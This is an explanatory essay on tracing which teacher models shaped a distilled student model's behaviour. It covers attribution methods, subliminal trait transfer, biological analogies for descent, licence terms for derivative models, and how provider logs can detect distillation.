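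*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) considers dropping the rule that interchangeable sources get equal credit. One way is to average only over orders in which teacher A comes before teacher B. If the two are interchangeable, A then gets all 26 points and B gets none. This suits a case in which B only passed on what it had learned from A.

Putting the older teacher first doesn't always increase its share. In the three-teacher example, three of the six orders put A before B, and averaging over those gives A 25.3 points, B 18.7 and C −2. A's share falls by six points because the 14 points that A and B produce together go to B, which always comes after A. This ordering gives the older teacher credit for whatever the two duplicate, and the younger one credit for whatever they achieve only in combination. Neither way of averaging replaces the experiment of retraining B.

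### The order of training

The calculations so far assume that the student trains on a mixture of all its teachers' text. But developers often train in stages, and later text can undo the effects of earlier text. Jang and colleagues found that students trained on one teacher's answers and then on a second teacher's eventually looked like students of the second teacher alone.

Suppose a trait rises from 4% to 30% while the student trains on A's text and then falls to 6% while it trains on B's. A student trained only on B's text also reaches 6%. At least three answers for A are defensible:

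| Method | A's effect | B's effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −24 | −24 |
| Shapley value, always training on A before B | 13 | −11 | 2 |
| Adding up the changes during the actual training | 26 | −24 | 2 |

Leave-one-out gives A no credit because the final student would be the same without it. Adding up the changes gives A 26 points for an effect that had disappeared by the end. *ShapleyLaw* also adds up changes, following a single training run and crediting each language with its estimated contribution at each step. This avoids retraining, but the paper points out that it doesn't measure what would happen in an independently trained model. Retraining with the stages in their original order is better for explaining the released student's behaviour.

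### Traits spread thinly over many examples

In subliminal learning, no single list of numbers has much effect, and a reader can't see which lists matter. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could find the lists that matter. They took number lists from teachers with a favourite animal and scored each list by its estimated effect on how readily a student would name that animal. They used three models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, with three animals for each model.

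To check the scores, the researchers ranked the data by score, divided it into ten equal parts and trained a new student on each. If the scores were right, the student trained on the highest-scoring tenth would show the preference most. They expressed the difference in preference between the students trained on the highest and lowest tenths as a fraction of the effect of training on all the data.

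The best method, influence functions with EK-FAC, gave results indistinguishable from zero for whole lists in three of the nine combinations. It worked better on individual tokens, where the gap was between 0.25 and 1.30 in every combination. For a Qwen student and a preference for dogs, the highest-scoring 10% of tokens passed on as much of the preference as the full dataset. The signal seems to lie in a few tokens scattered across many lists, so averaging over a list dilutes it.

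Adding up the scores of all of a teacher's examples could partly compensate, because random errors tend to cancel. Suppose the real signal in each example's score is a fiftieth of the size of its random error. Over 10,000 examples, the total signal would be about twice the total error, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of examples, while independent errors grow only with its square root. Over 90,000 examples, the signal would be about six times the error.

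But adding more examples doesn't remove systematic errors, and Weckbecker and colleagues found signs of these. In some Llama and OLMo tests, the lowest-scoring tokens passed on the preference about as well as the highest-scoring ones, and the researchers don't know why. Adding up scores by teacher would count these low-scoring tokens against their teacher, even though they helped produce the trait.

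Divergence tokens, to which Schrodi and colleagues attribute the effect, were usually the better guide at the token level. Finding them requires comparable teachers with other preferences, which an investigator may not have. Each student's data also came from a single teacher, so the experiments tested whether the methods can find influential examples, but not whether they can divide a preference among teachers.

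### When a teacher's trait raises a different trait

So far, the investigator has known which trait to measure. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, show that a teacher's trait can strengthen a different trait in the student. They gave each teacher one of 30 traits, such as a favourite colour, and trained a student on its unrelated output, such as number lists. They then measured the change in the student's log-probability for all 30 traits:

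SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [p_after(z′) / p_before(z′)]

Here z is the teacher's trait and z′ is the trait measured in the student. A table of these values has one row per teacher, and the entries where z and z′ are the same show ordinary transfer.

They repeated this with 900 students across 30 settings, which varied in model, kind of trait and type of training text. In 678 students (75%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, at least one such trait belonged to the same group as the teacher's, such as the same family of colours. These are relative gains, so a trait can rise a lot and still be unlikely, but the researchers report the same pattern in the final probabilities.

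One teacher preferred vermilion. Its student's log-probability for "vermilion" was only 0.16 higher than a control student's, which makes the answer about 17% more likely. The difference was 6.21 for "scarlet" and 10.89 for "red", which makes "red" more than 50,000 times as likely. Early in training, all three colours had gained about equally, but red and scarlet later gained more than vermilion.

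An investigator tracing a preference for red might therefore look for a teacher that prefers red and overlook the real source. Retraining without each teacher's text in turn would avoid this mistake, because it doesn't depend on what the teachers prefer. Measuring several related traits in every student would also help, since a test for vermilion alone would have missed most of this teacher's effect.

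Zhao and Zhong also gave single teachers two or more favourite colours. In this table, a score is the student's log-probability for "red" compared with a control student:

| Teacher's favourite colours | Score for "red" |
|---|---|
| Red | 8.76 |
| Red, scarlet | 10.24 |
| Red, scarlet, crimson | 8.56 |
| Red, scarlet, crimson, vermilion | 7.51 |
| Red, cerulean | 5.05 |
| Red, cerulean, azure | −1.27 |
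| Red, cerulean, azure, vermilion | 0.82 |

Adding vermilion lowered the preference for red when the other colours were reds but raised it when they were blues. If separate teachers behave the same way, a teacher's contribution could be positive or negative depending on the others, so no single number would describe it well.

The evidence for that is only suggestive. All the colours were in one teacher's instructions, so the student's training numbers may differ from a mixture of text by separate teachers. Each row comes from one training run, and the control student changes with the number of colours. Zhao and Zhong chose these lists as illustrations. In a more systematic comparison, they trained 100 students, each on the output of a teacher with two favourite colours. One colour ended above the control and the other below it in 58% of the pairs whose internal representations pointed in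 opposing directions, compared with 22% of the pairs with similar representations. All the students started from the same model as their teachers.

### Tests with known sources

Few studies have tested attribution on synthetic data with known sources and checked the results by retraining. Besides the experiment with number lists, the closest is *From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 artificial tasks. A program generated the tasks and recorded the mechanisms it used in each, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut.

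The researchers removed the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores and retrained the model from scratch for the same number of training steps. Its average score on real tasks fell by 0.013, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing random tasks lowered the average score by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs. The tasks with high influence scores therefore mattered more than random ones, although the effect was small.

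One attribution method can be better than another at recognising a source but worse at finding the examples that changed the model. When Bouadi and colleagues attributed the model's behaviour on tests with shortcuts, the tasks that TracIn ranked highest contained shortcuts 1.81 times as often as the average task, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But among the tasks with shortcuts, removing those that influence functions ranked highest had a larger effect, relative to random removal, than removing those that TracIn ranked highest (0.030 against 0.023). By analogy, recognising which teacher wrote an example wouldn't show how much the example contributed.

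Summing the scores by mechanism made them slightly more consistent across repeated estimates. For influence functions, the rank correlation between repetitions rose from 0.85 to 0.91. This mildly supports scoring teachers instead of single examples, though consistent estimates can still be wrong. The mechanisms also often occurred together in one task, so they were less distinct than separate teachers would be.

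Neither experiment divides a language model's behaviour among several teachers and then checks the shares by retraining. An experiment that did so could work like this:

1. Make three teachers from one model. Give A a strong preference for red, B a weak preference for red, and C a preference for vermilion. Keep a neutral copy as a control.
2. Divide a set of prompts into three equal parts and assign one to each teacher. Have the neutral copy answer all of them.
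3. Train students on all eight combinations of teachers, using the neutral copy's answers wherever a teacher is missing. Vary which teacher gets which prompts.
4. Before looking at the other students, estimate each teacher's effect from the student that had all three, using summed influence scores, TRAK, TracIn and the correction for interactions.
5. Compare these estimates with the leave-one-out effects and Shapley shares from the retrained students.

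Influence functions estimate the effect of removing text, but here neutral answers replace the teacher's text. The estimate for a teacher should therefore also include the effect of adding those answers.

The experiment would need many students, because results can vary with the random seed used in training. Suppose the trait rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of five points. With ten students per combination, a Shapley share would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, too large to distinguish a share like C's −1.7 from zero. With 20 students per combination, or 160 in total, the standard error would fall to about 0.8. Training that many students is feasible if they are small models trained with LoRA.

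The estimates should also beat a simple rule that divides the gain according to how much text each teacher supplied, which here would give each teacher a third. Further versions could train B on A's text, have two teachers write nearly identical answers, present the teachers in stages, or use teachers from different model families. If the estimates matched retraining only in the original version, developers could rely on them for students trained on a mix of text from independent teachers, but not for students like DeepSeek's, whose teachers share a base model and much of their training.

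## What should count as ancestry, and how should it be recorded?

By training two more students, DeepSeek could calculate how much each of its 7B student's two teachers contributed to a behaviour. A teacher that contributed nothing to that behaviour could still be an ancestor, just as a child can look nothing like her grandmother and still be descended from her. Developers who document models and companies that license them need a rule for what counts as an ancestor. Philosophers of biology have long argued about a similar question, when one living thing counts as the offspring of another.

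### Four criteria

The strictest criterion is material continuity. Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, argues that reproduction requires material overlap, in which some parts of the offspring were once parts of the parent. A dividing cell meets this condition because the two new cells at first consist entirely of pieces of the old one. Half of a torn painting would also meet it. A photocopy of the painting doesn't, and Griesemer classes it as copying, which transfers structure but not matter. He also requires offspring to develop the ability to reproduce, but not to resemble their parents in any particular trait.

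Taken literally, this criterion excludes both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1 as parents of DeepSeek's student. DeepSeek obtained a copy of Alibaba's weights, but no part of Alibaba's computers came with it, so the file was like the photocopy. Griesemer was writing about organisms, so applying his criterion to models means replacing matter with numbers and asking whether some of a model's weights began as another model's weights. The student would then descend from Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not from R1, which supplied only text. This adaptation is reasonable, but it gives up the physical transfer that separated reproduction from copying.

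His explanation of why the transfer matters is easier to adapt to models. An egg contains working machinery, so it depends far less on its surroundings than a blueprint, which needs a receiver that can already act on it. Weights and text differ in much the same way. Copied weights include what the parent learned, even skills that never appear in its outputs, whereas a teacher's number lists pass on a strong preference mainly to copies of the teacher's own base model.

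Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, rejects the requirement of material overlap. His main counterexample is retroviruses such as HIV. The virus causes an infected cell to copy the viral genes into its own DNA, and the cell later builds new virus particles from its own materials. Apart from accidental recycling, no part of the new virus was ever part of the old one. Yet retroviruses reliably pass on small variations and evolve. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, because the parent determines the offspring's form without supplying its matter. He accepts that this kind of reproduction depends on other things that reproduce in the usual way, such as the host's cells.

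A teacher's text also transmits form without weights, so someone who holds this view could accept R1 as a parent. How well the comparison fits depends on where the student started. A fine-tuned student existed before it was trained on the teacher's text, so it is more like a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins with the same amino acid sequence misfold in the same way. A prion changes one property of something that already existed, and Godfrey-Smith considers it a very dubious case of reproduction. A student that starts from random weights and learns only from a teacher's text is closer to the virus. Godfrey-Smith sets no boundary between the two cases, and leaves open what kind of causal influence, and how much, a parent must have.

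Under the criterion of counterfactual dependence, an earlier model is an ancestor if the later model would behave differently without it, whether or not anything was copied. Researchers in training-data attribution rely on this idea when they retrain a model without some of its data. Descent through data is narrower, because the influence must also pass through training on the earlier model's outputs. Without that restriction, a rival model would count as an ancestor if its launch persuaded the developer to train the later model.

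The criterion still needs a threshold, because removing even one sentence from a training set will usually change some weights, and therefore some output probabilities, slightly. A sensible minimum is the variation among students that differ only in random seed. Suppose a trait appears in 12% of answers when students train on a teacher's text and 11% when they don't, with a standard deviation of five percentage points across seeds. With ten students in each group, the one-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it is no evidence that the teacher changed anything.

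If two teachers are interchangeable, a test that removes one teacher at a time would count neither, because the other still produces the same behaviour in the student. A better test considers every combination of the other teachers. It counts teacher i if v(S and i) differs from v(S) for at least one set S of those teachers, where v is the measured behaviour of a student trained on that set's text. Both interchangeable teachers pass this test, because each changes the student's behaviour when the other is absent.

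Resemblance is the easiest criterion to apply, but neither Griesemer nor Godfrey-Smith accepts it. Griesemer bases evolutionary theory on genealogy, and contrasts his view with Richard Dawkins's idea of the replicator, which he considers grounded in similarity. Godfrey-Smith points out that many ferns look nothing like their offspring, because their spores grow into small, flat, heart-shaped plants whose own offspring are leafy ferns. Unrelated models can also give similar answers after training on similar web text. Resemblance is a clue to descent, and it matters in itself to a company that wants to know whether a rival product behaves like its own, whatever the cause.

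### Bacteria and manuscripts

Bacteria inherit genes from their parent cell, but they can also take up DNA from unrelated bacteria. Biologists call this horizontal gene transfer, and it is one way antibiotic resistance spreads between species. The recipient keeps its own line of descent and gains a gene from elsewhere, much as DeepSeek's student model combines Qwen's weights with habits learned from R1's text. A gene's history can therefore differ from the history of the cells that carry it, and biologists track both.

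The comparison with gene transfer fails when an investigator tries to identify what was passed on. A transferred gene is a distinct stretch of DNA that a biologist can sequence, compare with related genes in other species, and often delete to see what changes. Training on a teacher's text can slightly shift billions of weights that also store everything else the student has learned, so there may be no separate piece to remove. The genetic code is nearly the same in all species, so a recipient usually builds the same protein from a gene as the donor did, but number lists that give one model a preference for cats may have almost no effect on another.

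Scholars who study how ancient texts were passed down have a similar problem, because a medieval scribe might copy one manuscript and then correct the copy against a second. They call this contamination, and a family tree that gives each manuscript one parent can't record it. Their best evidence of descent is shared mistakes. Two manuscripts may agree on a correct reading because both preserve the original, but an odd error in both suggests that one was copied from the other or that both came from the same faulty source. For the same reason, two models' correct solutions to the same equation are little evidence of descent, while an unusual mistake or stock phrase found in both is stronger evidence.

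Scribes, however, try to reproduce the text in front of them, so a scholar can compare two manuscripts word by word. A student model writes answers to questions its teacher may never have seen, so there are usually no matching passages to compare. An investigator has to compare habits such as patterns of grammar, which many unrelated models share. Most students also start with weights trained on a large amount of other text, while a scribe normally starts with a blank page.

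### Six hard cases

The table applies the four criteria to cases in which an earlier model influenced a later one, or might have. The two models are assumed to have started from separate weights, so no case meets the criterion of material continuity.

| Case | Did the later model copy form? | Would it behave differently? | Does it resemble the earlier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher only scores the student's text | Only from probabilities or scores | Often | Perhaps in a few traits |
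| Another model paraphrases the teacher's answers | Content more than wording | Probably | Less than with the original answers |
| The teacher only ranks existing answers | Hardly | Sometimes | Perhaps in the ranked preference |
| The teacher taught the student's teacher | Only what the middle model passed on | Not necessarily | Usually less than the middle model does |
| A large corpus contains a few of its outputs | A few sentences | Usually too little to detect | Usually no more than chance |
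| Training on its outputs left no measurable trait | Unknown | Nobody has shown it | No |

Tang and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on a preference just by scoring text, even though every word of the training text comes from other sources. If "form" means only text, this teacher is not a parent. That would be odd, because a full set of probabilities at each position gives the student more information than a written answer would. When the teacher scores only the token the student wrote, it supplies a single number, so there is much less form to copy. A definition based on dependence covers both cases without specifying how many numbers amount to a form.

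A paraphrased answer is like a translation, which can descend from a book without sharing a word with it. The steps of an argument may come from the original teacher and the wording from the paraphrasing model. Both models are sources, and the student could depend on them for different behaviours. A test of style might identify only the paraphrasing model.

A model that only ranks answers is harder to accept as a parent. A dog breeder who decides which dogs mate changes the puppies, but nobody calls the breeder their ancestor, and a teacher that selects among existing answers has a similar role. Unlike the puppies, though, a student can take on the selector's own preference, as in the experiment where a model instructed to love owls chose among answers in a public dataset. If ancestry means dependence, the selector counts. So does the small Qwen model that graded web pages for Qwen2-Math,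 if its grades made a difference, but calling that model a parent would mislead most readers. A record should therefore state what the earlier model did rather than use one word for every role.

Dependence differs from ordinary ancestry because it doesn't always pass down a line. My great-grandmother is my ancestor whatever I inherited from her. Suppose model B learned to write "large" instead of "big" from model A's text, and model C then learned from B's arithmetic, which contains neither word. A changed B and B changed C, but A may have made no difference to C. The chain of training is still worth recording, because someone may later find a trait that passed through all three models.

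The web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included answers from OpenAI's models, but these were a small part of a large corpus. Godfrey-Smith starts from an informal definition of reproduction that requires specific earlier individuals to be the main cause of a new one. No single model would meet that condition through a web crawl, which contains the work of so many people and programs. But a cut-off based on the share of training text would miss small amounts of text that can have a large effect, such as the 30 replies that taught a Qwen model to censor questions about Taiwan.

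If an investigator finds no inherited trait in a student trained on a teacher's outputs, the student may have inherited nothing, or the investigator may have measured the wrong thing. A student that mentions wolves under one system prompt may rarely do so under another, and later training can hide or remove a trait. Without a measured trait, the evidence shows that the student trained on the teacher's outputs, but not that it descends from the teacher through data.

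No single criterion gives a sensible answer in all six cases. The most practical solution is to record a link whenever a developer used one model's weights or outputs in training another, and to treat the effect of that use as a separate question. Developers know what they used if they kept notes, but they seldom know what difference it made, and they shouldn't have to run a retraining experiment before recording a link.

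### Licences that already take a position

Some companies have had to define descent for legal reasons. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last changed on 1 April 2026, apply to most of its Gemma models. They define "Model Derivatives" as modified versions of Gemma, works based on it, and any other model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, parameters, operations or output "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The definition explicitly includes training on synthetic text from Gemma, so a student model with none of Gemma's weights can have the same status as a fine-tuned copy. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* contain an almost identical definition for another family of models.

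Anyone who distributes a derivative of Gemma must include a copy of Google's terms and pass on their use restrictions as an enforceable condition. If Google ends the agreement because a developer broke it, the developer must delete its derivatives as well as Gemma itself. Google claims no rights in the text Gemma writes, and the terms state that outputs are not derivatives, but training a model on that text can still help make the model a derivative.

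The definition combines three of the four criteria: weights, the copying of patterns, and similar performance. But it also depends on what the developer was trying to achieve, which none of the criteria does. A developer whose web crawl happens to include Gemma's answers isn't trying to make a model perform like Gemma, so the resulting model would probably fall outside the definition even if it acquired some of Gemma's habits. A failed attempt to imitate Gemma is less clear, because the developer had the purpose but arguably no patterns passed to the new model.

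It is also debatable whether a student of a student counts as a derivative. In Google's terms, "Output" includes text from a derivative as well as text from Gemma, so a model trained on a derivative's text could be a derivative too. But the definition of a derivative refers to the "Output of Gemma", which could be read to mean only text from Gemma itself.

Google announced Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 (Seroter, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, 2026) and released it instead under Apache 2.0, a general software licence with no rule about models trained on outputs (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). A student of Gemma 3 may therefore be a derivative by contract, while an otherwise identical student trained in the same way on Gemma 4's outputs is not.

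Meta separates the two kinds of descent. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a product or model that incorporates Llama is a derivative work, and whoever distributes it must supply the licence and display "Built with Llama". A model trained on synthetic text from Llama might not incorporate Llama, so it doesn't need those words, but its name must begin with "Llama". In Meta's example, a developer uses Llama 3.1-405B to write some of the pretraining data for its own model, then releases the model as "Llama Xxxx".

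The rule is broader than the example. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* applies it to anyone who uses Llama "or any outputs or results" to create, train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a model and then distributes that model. Meta used the same wording for Llama 3.2. The clause sets no minimum amount and doesn't mention resemblance. It could well cover training that used a Llama model only to score or rank answers, since a score is a result. It also seems to cover training that passed on no trait, because using the outputs to train a model is enough.

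A model's name is a crude record of its ancestry. The "Llama" prefix applies whether a developer started from Llama's weights or only used its text, so it hides the distinction that Meta's own explanation makes. It also doesn't identify the version, and if a second company adopted the same rule, a model that drew on both companies' models couldn't begin with both names. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't allow developers to train other models on the outputs, but Meta began to allow it with Llama 3.1 if developers gave attribution. Licences can therefore show what a company wants from its users, which can change between releases while the technical relationship stays the same.

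### A record with two kinds of link

A better record would have one entry for each source of weights and one for each source of training signal. Horwitz and colleagues hoped that family trees would settle disputes over licences, but a tree that allows each model one parent couldn't settle a dispute about Google's definition, because it has no place for a teacher. Each entry should state what passed from one model to the other, when, how much, at what stage of training, and how anyone knows. The entries for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could look like this:

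| | Weight link | Data link | Data link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1 checkpoint after its first round of reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 |
| **What passed** | All the starting weights | Reasoning and answers that DeepSeek judged correct and readable | Some of the text in a general set of examples |
| **Date** | Between the base's release in 2024 and January 2025 | Before January 2025 | Before January 2025 |
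| **Amount** | About seven billion weights | About 600,000 examples, two to three passes | Part of about 200,000 examples, two to three passes |
| **Stage** | Start of fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| **Evidence** | DeepSeek's documents; anyone can compare the weights | DeepSeek's paper | DeepSeek's paper |
| **Known effect** | Not needed to establish the link | Style tests match the student to R1 | Not measured separately |

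Even for a model as well documented as this one, the dates are vague and it is unclear how much text DeepSeek-V3 wrote. The bottom row is separate because people will often learn about an effect long after the release. That row should also include failed searches, with the prompts used, so that nobody copying the entry shortens "no effect found" to "no effect".

The record should identify sources by checkpoint and date rather than by model name. DeepSeek trained the finished R1 on text generated by an earlier R1 checkpoint, so a record that used only names would contain an arrow from R1 to itself. If checkpoints and dates are recorded, every arrow runs from an earlier version to a later one, and a reader can trace them back without looping. The same applies whenever a developer trains a model on its own earlier answers.

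A model's record needs to list only its direct sources, provided that each source has its own record through which readers can trace more distant ancestors. A teacher's record can also help predict what the teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues taught models a preference for bears through documents written in either the first or the third person. The first-person documents gave the teacher a stronger preference but passed less of it to the student, so someone who only questioned the two teachers would have wrongly predicted which would pass on more.

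The entry for amount should give the number of different examples and the number of training steps. When teachers scored students' text, a few hundred different samples, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that Tang and colleagues got from 20,000. A record that gave only a percentage of all training tokens would make such a teacher's influence look trivial. For a teacher that scores or ranks, the developer should record the number of judgements and keep the queries.

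The entry for evidence keeps readers from mistaking suspected links for established ones. DeepSeek's statement that it trained a Qwen model on its reasoning data is much better evidence than the finding that QwQ-32B's predictions moved towards R1's answers between two versions. Both could appear in a public record, but the entry for the second should include the method, the candidate pool and the reference checkpoint, and the link should be marked as suspected until somebody finds documents or runs a suitable control.

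### What existing forms ask for

Hugging Face lets developers name one or more base models in the description of a model they upload. They can also specify whether theirs is a fine-tuned version, an adapter such as a LoRA update, a merge, or a quantised copy, which stores the weights with less precision. The site uses these entries to draw a model tree on the model's page. The entries record descent through weights fairly well when developers fill them in, but none of the four relationships describes a teacher model that supplied only outputs.

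A separate field for datasets can lead readers to the teacher indirectly. A developer might list a public collection of R1's reasoning traces, and a reader who opened the collection's page could find out where the traces came from. But this takes an extra step for every dataset, and it fails if the dataset is private or if its description omits the model that wrote it. Adding "teacher" to the list of relationships would be a small change, but recording amounts and stages of training would require new fields.

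The EU comes closer to recording both links. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for this in July 2025. A provider that has modified an existing general-purpose model must name the original. In a section on synthetic data, the provider must state whether it generated training data with AI, including for distillation, and identify the models it used.

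The template still leaves gaps. A provider can complete the section on synthetic data without stating how many tokens each teacher generated or at which stage the student trained on them. The section covers data that the provider generated or had others generate for it, so it would omit answers from OpenAI's models that a crawler collected from the web. It is also unclear whether a teacher that only scored or ranked answers counts as having generated data. Many of the fine-tuned models shared online come from individuals or small groups who may have no duty to publish a summary.

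### What a provider's logs can add

A form is useful only if developers fill it in honestly, and a company that used a rival's model in violation of its terms has reason not to. The rival may have its own evidence. If it offers the model only through a commercial service, every question and answer passes through its computers, and it can log them.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, details of the requests and other technical clues. Some of the requests it attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers. Those grades would be useful for reinforcement learning but would not appear in the training text.

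Logs can record the exact version of the teacher, the dates and the full text of every answer, which no test of the finished student can recover. They can also show that there were enough answers to leave a recognisable signature. Jang and colleagues found such signatures in students trained on about 1,000 answers, and Anthropic attributed at least 150,000 exchanges to each of the three companies.

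A provider can't see what happens to an answer after sending it. The customer might train on it, discard it, use it to test another model, or sell it. Even if some answers entered a training set, the provider's logs don't show which model learned from them, at what stage, or what difference they made. The provider also has to infer which accounts belong to a company, and outsiders can't check that inference unless the provider releases data about its customers. A provider can also miss cases where a student model learns from its model's outputs, for example through a public dataset of old conversations. For models with public weights, such as R1, there may be no central log, because anyone can run them privately.

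A provider's logs would therefore support an entry in the record such as "company X collected about this many answers from this version of the teacher". Linking those answers to a particular student requires testing the student. Logs make such tests much stronger. Sander and colleagues found that a watermark is far easier to detect when the tester has the student's actual training text.

A provider could also test a suspect model without using a watermark. For each logged prompt, it would generate a second answer with the same version of the teacher and the same settings, and keep that answer private. Because the same random process produced both answers, a suspect that was never trained on the teacher's answers to those prompts should assign a higher probability to the answer the provider sent about half of the time. If the suspect assigned a higher probability to the sent answer in 5,200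 of 10,000 independent pairs, the result would be four standard deviations above chance.

General resemblance between teacher and suspect couldn't explain that result, because it would affect both answers equally. The test would require the suspect's probabilities and a version of the teacher that the provider can still run. It could easily miss a student that saw each answer only once or learned from paraphrases. A positive result would be strong evidence that the logged answers influenced the suspect, though the answers might have reached the suspect through a dataset that the account holder sold or published.
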